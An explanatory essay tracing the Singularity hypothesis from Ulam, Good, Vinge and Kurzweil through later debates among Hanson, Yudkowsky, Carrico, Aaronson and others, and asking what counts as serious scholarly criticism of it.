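# Has the Singularity hypothesis received serious scholarly criticism?

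## What is the Singularity hypothesis, and which version is in dispute?

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, usually the intelligence of machines, will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. In its best-known form, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and the process repeats until, before long, machines are far more intelligent than any human. Since the 1990s supporters have complained that critics mock this idea without reading the work on it, and some opponents have answered that it never earned a scholarly hearing. Both complaints are hard to assess because writers have used "Singularity" to mean fast technological change in general, a future that nobody can foresee, and machines that improve themselves. A sound argument against one of these claims may not apply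 to the others.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In a 1958 tribute to the computer pioneer John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to an earlier version of the idea from the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", and he later expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025.

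The British statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper is about a theory of how brain cells work together, but it is famous for an argument only a few sentences long. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good expected this machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did.

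Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to Good's machine. By Vinge's own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, this happened on a discussion panel in 1982. In a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass a point beyond which nobody could see, much as nobody can see into the centre of a black hole. Vinge was also worried, as a novelist, that nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead.

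Ten years later came a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. AI enthusiasts had been making promises with a thirty-year horizon for thirty years already, so Vinge named dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The event in question is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes:

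- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on hardware's steady improvement up to 1993. He guessed that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI from scratch. He thought von Neumann had still been describing ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he believed, technology would only produce riches that people never properly absorbed.

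Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Or engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware progress would level off. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future. That its best-known advocate published conditions under which the idea would be false counts against the charge that it was never open to criticism.

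In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and gave it a different basis, the "law of accelerating returns". According to this law, evolution uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its progress speeds up exponentially, and technology continues biological evolution. When one method runs out (shrinking transistors, for example), another replaces it. Success also attracts more resources, so the rate of growth itself increases. Kurzweil traced the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a Singularity in the mid-2040s, when human and machine intelligence would merge. Vinge had used hardware trends only to estimate when a superhuman mind would arrive, whereas Kurzweil made the trend itself the basis of his theory.

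### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays the same, but exponential growth can be slower than it sounds. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years.

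Under hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink so fast that the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Thorstad cites a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

A single equation, which Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses for the growth of knowledge, covers both cases:

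dx/dt = g · x^φ

Here x is the stock of knowledge, g is a positive constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, even slightly, x becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is between 0 and 1, knowledge keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. The outcome therefore depends heavily on φ, which researchers have to estimate from data.

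An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling K. Its equation is dx/dt = r · x · (K − x), with r a constant. While x is small, the factor (K − x) hardly changes and growth looks exponential. As x nears K, the factor shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Early on, the curve is easy to mistake for an exponential one, or for something faster. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model it reaches infinity in 2026. Thorstad contrasts this with a 2019 United Nations projection in which population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

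Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. *One Half an Argument*, his reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, describes the overall trend as a "cascade" of these curves, each standing for one technological paradigm. To refute him, a critic therefore has to show that the succession of technologies will fail or that the sum of the curves has its own ceiling, not just that one technology has levelled off.

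### The speed explosion

A simple calculation produces an infinity at a finite date. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published the argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, condensed it in 1996. The philosopher David Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010), where he also states Good's reasoning formally.

Suppose that two years of design work are enough to double the speed of computers. Now let machines with human-level minds take over the work, and let them run on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, the next in six months, and the next in three. The total is

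2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the machines run about a thousand times faster than at the start. Less than two days of the four years remain, and the next doubling takes about 17 hours.

Chalmers does not expect infinite speed, because the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. He still thinks the argument gives some reason to believe that speed could approach those limits, and human brains are probably nowhere near them. A more damaging doubt is whether every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much thought as the one before, the faster thinking only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is only exponential. The calculation also leaves out the time needed for work that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building a chip factory. Yudkowsky's article is now labelled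 "obsolete", and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

Speed also differs from intelligence. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, though they would reinforce each other if both occurred.

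### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007, these ideas had become mixed together in popular discussion. In an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, Yudkowsky separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive.

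The *event horizon* version comes from Vinge. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart.

The *intelligence explosion* is the version associated with Good and Yudkowsky. It relies on a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology, and technology can improve intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that machines reach superintelligence (intelligence far above that of the most capable human) before they hit physical limits.

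Yudkowsky noted that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, one could extend Moore's law, the observed doubling of chip capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. Vinge's school considers that period unpredictable, and Good's school would consider the forecast too slow because it expects the pace to jump once machines do the inventing.

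An objection to one version may not apply to the other. One objection is that exponential trends in hardware come to an end. If chip progress stalls and nothing replaces it, Kurzweil's dates are wrong, but Good's loop may still be possible, since a machine could improve its software on the chips it already has. Chalmers rejects hardware extrapolation as a guide because software is the bottleneck, but he still defends the intelligence explosion.

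The strong claim of Vinge's school, that nothing about a smarter mind can be predicted, is false as it stands. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves but can foresee very well who will win. This objection does not affect Kurzweil, whose method depends on prediction, or Good, who never mentions prediction in his argument.

A critic of Good might argue that every improvement makes the next one harder to find, so that each leads on average to less than one more and the chain reaction dies out. Thorstad develops an objection of this kind. But Vinge needs only one mind smarter than any human, perhaps an enhanced human mind, and no chain reaction after it. Kurzweil's curve describes technology as a whole, with human inventors included, and does not wait for a machine to redesign itself. (Evidence that research in general is getting harder would reach Kurzweil too.)

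The objection that nothing physical ever becomes infinite does not apply to any of the three schools. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on CITP Blog, a Princeton technology-policy site, traces the word to mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity. But Vinge used the image of a black hole in 1983, and he explained in a 2005 talk that a singularity need not involve anything becoming infinite. Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and found few if any writers who thought literally infinite progress plausible. One of the nine is nearly the opposite, the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

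Yudkowsky complained of another meaning, which comes from people who have read a blog post about a newspaper article. To them, the Singularity is a religion for geeks, based on some nerds' belief that something huge and unspecified is about to happen. Mocking that belief does not address any premise that Good, Vinge or Kurzweil put forward.

### The transhumanist additions

Many readers met the hypothesis together with other ideas. One is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing and death. Kurzweil's 2005 book also has sections on uploading the human brain (copying a person's mind into a computer), reversing ageing, and the trillions of dollars that accelerating technology would generate. The core hypothesis doesn't depend on any of these, because machines could design better machines even if people still died of old age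 and most of them were poor.

Uploading combines two claims. The first is that engineers could emulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers gives this as one reason to expect human-level AI, so refuting it would weaken his case, although other routes to AI would remain. The second is that the person survives the copying, and Good's argument does not depend on this.

Enhancement of the human mind is a different case, because two of Vinge's four routes depend on it. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) separates a scenario in which artificial superintelligence emerges and may threaten human existence from one in which humans merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves. The second scenario usually also includes an end to disease and ageing. Eden attributes much of the trouble in the debate to confusion between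 the two. Human enhancement is the central claim of the second scenario, but greater intelligence would be enough to fulfil it without longer life.

### A definition that critics can use

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) introduced *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume with contributions from both supporters and critics. Thorstad takes from them a definition of a singularity hypothesis with three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Writers choose different quantities. Good uses intelligence, Kurzweil uses computations per second for a fixed sum of money, and others have used economic output. Eden later listed superintelligence as a separate component, explaining that the earlier definition had left it implicit.

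A critic can argue that the quantity in the definition makes no sense (there may be no single thing called "intelligence" to measure), that its growth will not accelerate for long enough, or that the result will not be a break in history. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that the quantity makes sense, but disputes that its growth will accelerate for long enough. How long it must accelerate depends on how large the break is supposed to be, and the proposed breaks are large. Chalmers's superintelligence is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

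Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the term more loosely in July 2026 when he said that "we are now in the singularity" and described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was claiming acceleration and was vague about any discontinuity, which is closer to Kurzweil's version than to Good's.

Most of the academic dispute concerns Good's version, which Chalmers calls the core sense of the term. Researchers now state it more narrowly. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better AI software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to expand chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because it requires building factories. Those factory delays undermine the four-year sum, but they are not an objection to a software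 explosion.

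## Who says serious criticism is missing, and what reasons do they give?

The economist Robin Hanson, who took the Singularity seriously, made an early complaint about the quality of the debate. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he wrote that conversations about the Singularity covered so much ground that they rarely examined any one topic critically. He did not accuse anyone of mockery or of failing to read. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion ran for two weeks that September on the email list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group.

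By 2009 supporters and critics were complaining about each other, and more angrily.

### The Futurisms exchange

The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal about technology and society, launched a blog called Futurisms that October to discuss transhumanism, "Singularitarianism" and related movements. Its writers criticized all of them. In November Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist, attacked Futurisms on his own blog. He approvingly quoted an article that said all prominent opponents of transhumanism are religious and named Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Bill McKibben. Anissimov added that the critics wanted immortality as much as he did but thought they could get it through magic.

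Futurisms replied on 29 November in The New Atlantis' *Looking for serious debate*. Much of the post is abuse (it calls Anissimov's comments "practically illiterate"), but it makes two substantive points. It argues that calling an argument religious does not refute it, and that Fukuyama, Kass and McKibben rely on premises that readers of any faith or none can judge.

The first comment under the post was a challenge to name "a single bioconservative paper of any sort" that engaged with "advanced" transhumanist writing. Bioconservatives oppose using technology to remake human nature. The commenter used "advanced" to mean work on the level of Nick Bostrom, Hanson, the Extropian philosopher Max More or Eliezer Yudkowsky, and explicitly excluded Kurzweil and other popular writers. Surviving copies of the page don't show commenters' names, but the editors addressed this commenter as Mr. Yudkowsky.

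Anissimov then offered a serious debate. He agreed that his post was not a refutation, said that nothing he had read on the blog had stuck in his mind, and promised to read some of the papers it linked to. So he had attacked the blog's writers before reading much of their work, which supporters usually accuse critics of doing.

In their answer to Yudkowsky, the editors denied that he could decide which transhumanists were serious. Kurzweil outsold everyone on his list, they pointed out, and had a place of honour at the latest Singularity Summit, the supporters' own conference. They then named work by their co-blogger Charles Rubin:

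- essays in The New Atlantis itself;
- a chapter in the 2008 book *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* that discusses More, Bostrom and David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association;
- a chapter in a 2008 volume from the President's Council on Bioethics, with a short response to Bostrom's essay in the same volume.

According to the editors, Bostrom had the chance to answer Rubin in that volume but declined. The reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, was one line in The New Atlantis' fullest copy of the page: "Okay, that 2008 book chapter seems reasonably engaged."

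Rubin's chapter *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008) meets the challenge only in part. It cites the right authors but relies mainly on what Rubin calls "admittedly popular presentations", chiefly a list of frequently asked questions by Bostrom and a statement of principles by More. He defends this by saying that the movement uses these documents to win followers. He argues that transhumanists and their critics disagree about what technology is for. Pearce, for example, expects brain engineering to one day make everyone permanently happy, and thinks people have a duty to bring this about. Rubin objects that people who approve of longer and happier lives have nothing like this in mind, so their approval doesn't count as support for it.

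Rubin's discussion of inevitability comes closest to the Singularity. Transhumanists often argue that restraint is useless because anyone who holds back lets rivals get ahead. Rubin grants that this argument is powerful but objects that, by the same logic, nobody should ever withhold dangerous knowledge. Yet Kurzweil himself joined the computer scientist Bill Joy in opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody could stop a Singularity, but it doesn't address whether self-improving machines would produce one if nobody tried to stop them.

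Yudkowsky's challenge was about transhumanism in general. A paper on the ethics of life extension could have met it, but a refutation of Good's argument would have counted only if a bioconservative had written it. Futurisms was also an unlikely place to find such a refutation. In a later quarrel with Anissimov, The New Atlantis explained that the blog's three writers disagreed about whether a Singularity would happen. One thought the broad predictions of transhumanism basically implausible, and the other two thought many of them possible at least in theory. All three agreed that a Singularity was not inevitable and that bringing one about would be a bad idea. The one chapter Yudkowsky conceded was about transhumanist values, and nobody in the exchange asked whether anyone had criticised the prediction of a Singularity.

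At least one supporter, Anissimov, later read the critics. The New Atlantis reported that he had described a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and had credited the blog and an essay by Rubin with prompting him.

### Hanson on Stross

Hanson made a more specific complaint in 2011, after the science fiction writer Charles Stross published the essay "Three arguments against the singularity". Stross wrote it partly because readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept mistaking him for a believer. He admitted he could not prove that no machine would ever bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence, but thought it unlikely because he thought human-equivalent AI unlikely. He argued that people want machines to perform human tasks and would leave out the need for sleep, the laziness and the private motives that come with a human mind.

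In *Stross on Singularity*, Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful supporters would agree that designers will try to leave human failings out of their machines. He said Stross had addressed none of the questions that divide people: when AI will appear, how fast and how locally it will improve, and how fast the world economy will grow as a result. Hanson attributed this to a "personal revulsion" against being associated with Singularity fans. A reader then quoted Stross as saying that he was "deathly tired" of fans asking how soon they could upload themselves.

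Hanson is mostly right on the substance. Good's loop needs a machine that is skilled at designing machines, and such a machine could be sleepless, obedient and without wishes of its own. Stross's argument would have been stronger if he had claimed that people would not want machines to design their successors. Chalmers allows for this in his version of Good's argument, which holds only if there are no "defeaters", one of which is disinclination. But the usual charge that critics haven't done the reading doesn't fit Stross, who had linked to one of Hanson's own posts.

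### Carrico's refusal to debate

Dale Carrico, a teacher of aesthetic and political theory, made the opposing complaint most bluntly. In April 2009 he told a supporter on his blog that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey were "quite simply not taken seriously" outside their own circle, at least for the claims that excited their followers. As evidence he pointed to citation indexes, which record how often researchers refer to one another's work, but he gave no figures. He argued that people who claim to speak for science have to accept its usual ways of deciding which claims deserve attention.

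Carrico also had a reason for refusing technical argument. Supporters kept steering him into disputes about timelines, he said, and they had "not earned the right" to that kind of discussion. Disputing the date of a Singularity would concede that there was something to date. Those who make extraordinary claims must persuade sceptics with evidence that meets ordinary scientific standards, and until they do, the interesting question is why the claims appeal to the people who hold them. Carrico considered this a question for literary study, psychology and ethnography. (He also thought the claims were a kind of faith, much as Anissimov thought of the criticism.)

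The point about the burden of proof is reasonable. The appeal to citations is weaker because it can become circular. If researchers take Carrico's advice and don't respond, the supporters' work goes uncited, and the lack of citations then becomes the reason for not responding.

Yudkowsky applied a similar rule to skeptics. In November 2009, on the discussion site Less Wrong, Hanson pressed him on why so many experts disagreed with him. A panel of AI academics had recently reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answered that the panel had published no arguments, and that apart from Hanson, and Bostrom and his colleagues, he knew of no academic who had even tried to consider his arguments. He felt little need to explain the disagreement of people who had not read them. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had neither written up his case in standard journal form nor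 asked the panel's members for their reasons, and that without a conversation he could go on believing he had no need to consider their opinions.

Yudkowsky did say what would change his mind. He would take notice if someone drew a feedback loop different from his and showed that it fitted the historical evidence equally well, even if that person had not read him.

### How much silence was there?

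In August 2009, by contrast, Bill Benzon complained that people had "debated to death" the notion of machines eclipsing humans. He was commenting on the National Humanities Center's online essay *Contemplating Singularity* (2009), and he found such discussions rather empty without a useful concept of intelligence.

There had been some debate. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the Singularity in June 2008. In it, *Singular Simplicity*, by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), rejected the whole story as "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". That November, Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts, and later in a book. Chalmers thought academics had neglected the subject but listed four exceptions: Bostrom, Hanson, Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent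 machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

What needs explaining, then, is why so little of the argument took place in academic journals. People on both sides have offered reasons.

### "It is not science"

This is Carrico's explanation, and others have shared it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) answered a colleague, David Sumpter, who had called talk of an intelligence explosion unscientific. Häggström compared the idea with a hypothesis from climate science that nobody serious excludes from science. He argued that the intelligence explosion can't be excluded either, because science accepts deduction as well as induction. He granted that the climate hypothesis is incomparably better supported, but he attributed this to the youth of the other field, which he did not consider a reason to call it unscientific.

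Häggström's argument only gets the hypothesis admitted to the discussion, though that is all he needs here.

Carrico's later work also counts against his explanation. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, an article in *Existenz*, Carrico (2013) argues that nobody can sensibly speak of technology as a whole accelerating, because there are only particular techniques, some of which are speeding up while others stall or disappear. Kurzweil can answer this objection to his premise by naming a quantity to measure, such as computations per dollar. Carrico adds that Moore's law gives no more reason to expect a superintelligent machine than a growing pile of abacuses would. Chalmers agrees with him about hardware trends. If supporters can answer or accept Carrico's objections, the idea was not too unscientific to argue about. His explanation accounts for why some critics refused to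 debate, but it does not show that they were right to refuse.

### "Critics avoid the best authors"

Yudkowsky's charge is true of some critics. In an earlier essay for The New Atlantis, Rubin reviewed four books: a survey of enhancement research by Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft software developer; a political programme by James Hughes, the director of the World Transhumanist Association; a set of future scenarios by the journalist Joel Garreau; and Michael Chorost's memoir of getting a cochlear implant. Garreau had interviewed Vinge and Kurzweil, but judging by Rubin's descriptions, none of the four books argues in detail for an intelligence explosion.

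However, the challenge's conditions excluded much of the existing criticism. Hanson was one of Yudkowsky's four "advanced" authors and had spent late 2008 arguing against Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion, but his objections did not count because he was not a bioconservative. As Hanson remarked in the exchange about the AI panel, Yudkowsky could always define understanding strictly enough to leave as few qualified critics as he liked.

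Futurisms also had a point about Kurzweil. The best-known statement of an idea is a legitimate target, even if other supporters find it embarrassing. Refuting Kurzweil's curves may not refute Good's loop, but it does refute what most readers understood the Singularity to be.

### "There was nothing short to criticise"

Late in 2009 Kaj Sotala, a contributor to Less Wrong, took up Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky had never written up his arguments properly. Sotala wrote that the arguments were scattered over "a huge mountain of posts" and that most outsiders could not seriously evaluate them. This was a problem for both would-be critics and readers who tentatively agreed. Since Yudkowsky apparently did not think a paper worth his time, Sotala proposed that the site's users write one for him, and opened a wiki page that anyone could edit. The journal *Minds and Machines* was planning a special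 issue on transhumanism, cognitive enhancement and AI, and wanted papers by January.

The comments help explain why the literature was thin. One commenter had recently reviewed models of the Singularity for a paper and found that certain ideas existed only as "folklore" with few citable sources. He expected that if he mentioned them without a source, outsiders would think he had invented them and insiders would think he was stealing the credit. Another warned that a critic might study and answer the new paper, then be told that it did not represent the best arguments for the Singularity. This commenter thought the paper would need enough endorsement from supporters to be worth criticising. Someone replied that good arguments, thorough coverage of earlier work and early publication would give it authority.

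This fails as a general explanation, because short statements did exist. Good's is only a few sentences long. Vinge's NASA paper is six pages long when printed, and a slightly changed version appeared in *Whole Earth Review* in the winter of 1993. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who could not finish Kurzweil's book, found Vinge's paper much clearer and used it as the starting point for *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011). Yudkowsky himself had written a chapter on AI and global risk, and a commenter asked Sotala whether everyone had forgotten it. Even the planned paper's reference list, in the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, included Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and several conference papers from 2009.

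The explanation is more plausible if it is limited to Yudkowsky's strong claim of a chain reaction. Good did not work out how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each step would take. One sceptic in Sotala's thread asked for precisely this, saying he would be convinced by an argument that people can reason about intelligence as they reason about the number of neutrons in a reactor. In 2009 a critic who wanted to test the chain-reaction claim would have had to piece it together from blog posts.

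The worry about disowned targets also had some basis, because Yudkowsky's challenge to Futurisms that same month had ruled out Kurzweil. The nearest thing to a test came in 2012, when the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and explained its reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser published responses, and the critic answered them. That is one case, and an unusual one, since a charity has an interest in replying to a body that advises donors.

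### "It was too speculative"

Chalmers thought academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers should have been very interested in the Singularity, but observed that they had not been. Even Good, an eminent academic, found little appreciation for his article at the time. Later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers wrote that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" was "perhaps" the reason for the lack of academic interest.

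This is plausible, and people at the time suggested an explanation for it. A commenter on Less Wrong asked what academics had learned from earlier false claims about AI, and whether they now protected their reputations by avoiding anything that sounded similar. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence either way.

Speculation can't be the whole explanation, though. Philosophers have argued for decades about creatures physically identical to humans but without consciousness, a thought experiment Chalmers helped make famous. And academics did respond to the Singularity once Chalmers had published on it. The contents list in *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* includes the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Barry Dainton, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Drew McDermott. The idea was still just as speculative, but a well-known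 philosopher had set it out in an academic journal as numbered premises that opponents could dispute, and the journal had given them space to reply. Academics seem to have been put off by speculation that lacked a respectable statement, which brings Chalmers's explanation close to Sotala's.

### "Relatively little worth saying"

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, explained in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) why he didn't work on the Singularity, though he knew the idea and didn't hold it in contempt. He had just read Kurzweil's 2005 book and had followed *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote, for two years. He found the idea compatible with the known laws of physics and "not so silly as not to merit a response", but gave five reasons for working on other things.

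Aaronson's most important reason was that easier questions come first. Computer scientists often face problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve, so they learn to look for a simpler question that somebody would have to answer anyway. Aaronson wanted to know what that simpler question was when people asked how to build a human-level AI or how long it will take. His second reason was that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. His third was comparative advantage. He thought there was "relatively little worth saying about the Singularity", others were already saying it well, and the rest had less need to work on it because a few clever people were devoting their lives to it.

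The fourth was the Doomsday Argument, which uses probabilistic reasoning to suggest that humanity may not have a long future. Aaronson took only a mild caution from it. The fifth was his own experience of AI research, which seemed to him an exciting field at a very early stage. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. Progress since then has made that guess hard to defend.

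Aaronson also objected to the claim that future minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. In the theory of computation, all machines above a certain threshold can simulate one another and differ only in speed. So a human might still follow a superior mind's thoughts by playing them in extreme slow motion. This objection addresses the central claim of Vinge's version, but it probably shows less than Aaronson wanted, because a clerk could carry out each step of a computation correctly without understanding what it was about.

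Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He said that flight and atomic energy had still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. Michael Vassar, another reader, thought that two of Aaronson's five reasons nearly contradicted each other. If distant goals usually turn out to be the wrong goals, people should rarely have reached one after many centuries of work, and Vassar could think of hardly any cases where they had. Yet Aaronson predicted that AI would take this path.

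Aaronson added a good deal in a single blog post, which drew more than a hundred comments, so the claim that there was little to add is not literally true. But it is more convincing than the other explanations as an account of how busy researchers decide what to write papers about. It also fits what one of Sotala's commenters expected of AI researchers, which was that they believed AI was possible but saw the state of their field too closely to get excited about prophecies of doom. Such researchers might read the arguments and form a view but never publish it in a journal. A journal search would then find nothing from them, although some were willing to talk. Aaronson also recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky, and in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* he apologised to his readers in case the two had agreed too much.

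## What should count as serious criticism, and what can citations show?

Whether a blog post like Aaronson's counts as serious criticism depends on the standard, and the people in these disputes used different standards. Carrico consulted citation indexes, Yudkowsky asked whether critics had read him, and Hanson wanted the arguments in standard journal form.

Their complaints fail to distinguish five features of a criticism: the critic's expertise, where the criticism was published, whether it cites the view and states it fairly, whether it gives reasons for denying a specific premise, and whether supporters can reply and have done so.

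### Which features are essential?

Expertise matters most when a premise is technical and readers can't check it themselves, but it can't settle the question because there are experts on both sides. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported a warning from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026) made a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in the newsletter Noahpinion. The newsletter's host recommended Ramez Naam as someone who had foreseen cheap solar power and batteries long before most people. That record is a reason to read Naam, but it doesn't show that his argument about AI is correct. Expertise is also of little use without reasons. The sceptical panel of AI academics in 2009 published no arguments,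 so nobody could learn from it where the hypothesis went wrong.

The place of publication is also only a sign of quality. Peer review usually means that a few specialists have asked for corrections, which has some value, but the same idea can appear with or without it. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in a self-published essay that human problem-solving ability lies mostly in tools and culture and only partly in brains. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg 2018), published in the journal *Foresight*, drew a similar distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a single mind, and "techne", a broader problem-solving ability that can also come from tools and other technology. Whether the distinction is sound doesn't depend on where it was published. Much of Yudkowsky's own case was on blogs in 2009, and it would be odd to hold his critics to a higher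 standard.

Serious criticism needs to state the view fairly so that readers can tell which version it affects. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, does this well by quoting supporters, who differ on timescale. Bostrom defines a "fast takeoff" as one that lasts "minutes, hours, or days". Yudkowsky expects superintelligence in "weeks or less" once self-improvement passes a critical point. Good gives no timescale. Luuk objects that physical experiments take months or years however intelligent the experimenter is. If that is right, it counts against a takeoff in days or weeks that depends on new physical technology, but Good's explosion could still happen slowly. A critic may attack a weak version of the view, as long as the conclusion is limited to that version.

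A serious criticism must also deny a premise, or a step from the premises to the conclusion, and give reasons, because otherwise there is nothing to assess. It can be serious even if those reasons turn out to be wrong.

The only essential part of the last feature is that other people can reply, so the critic has to publish reasons definite enough for someone to show that they are mistaken. If an actual reply were also necessary, supporters of the hypothesis could make any criticism unserious by ignoring it. Replies are still valuable because they help show which objections survive.

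Serious criticism, then, must state an identified view fairly, give reasons for denying some part of it, and leave room for a reply. These requirements apply to each argument separately, since the same article can contain a good argument and a lot of abuse.

### Horgan's blog post

*Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 *Scientific American* blog post by the science journalist John Horgan, is mostly abuse. Responding to a long, friendly *New York Times* article about Kurzweil, Horgan calls the Singularity a "cult" and suspects that Kurzweil may be "spouting it to peddle his books". He also finds the physicist Jonathan Huebner, a fellow sceptic, as "kooky" as Kurzweil for arguing that technological innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, but he doesn't explain what is wrong with the argument.

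Horgan thought the *Times* had implied that the Singularity deserves to be taken seriously because smart, accomplished people believe in it. He answered that there are smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists too, and that their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He is right that this is a bad argument for the Singularity, but that doesn't count against the Singularity itself.

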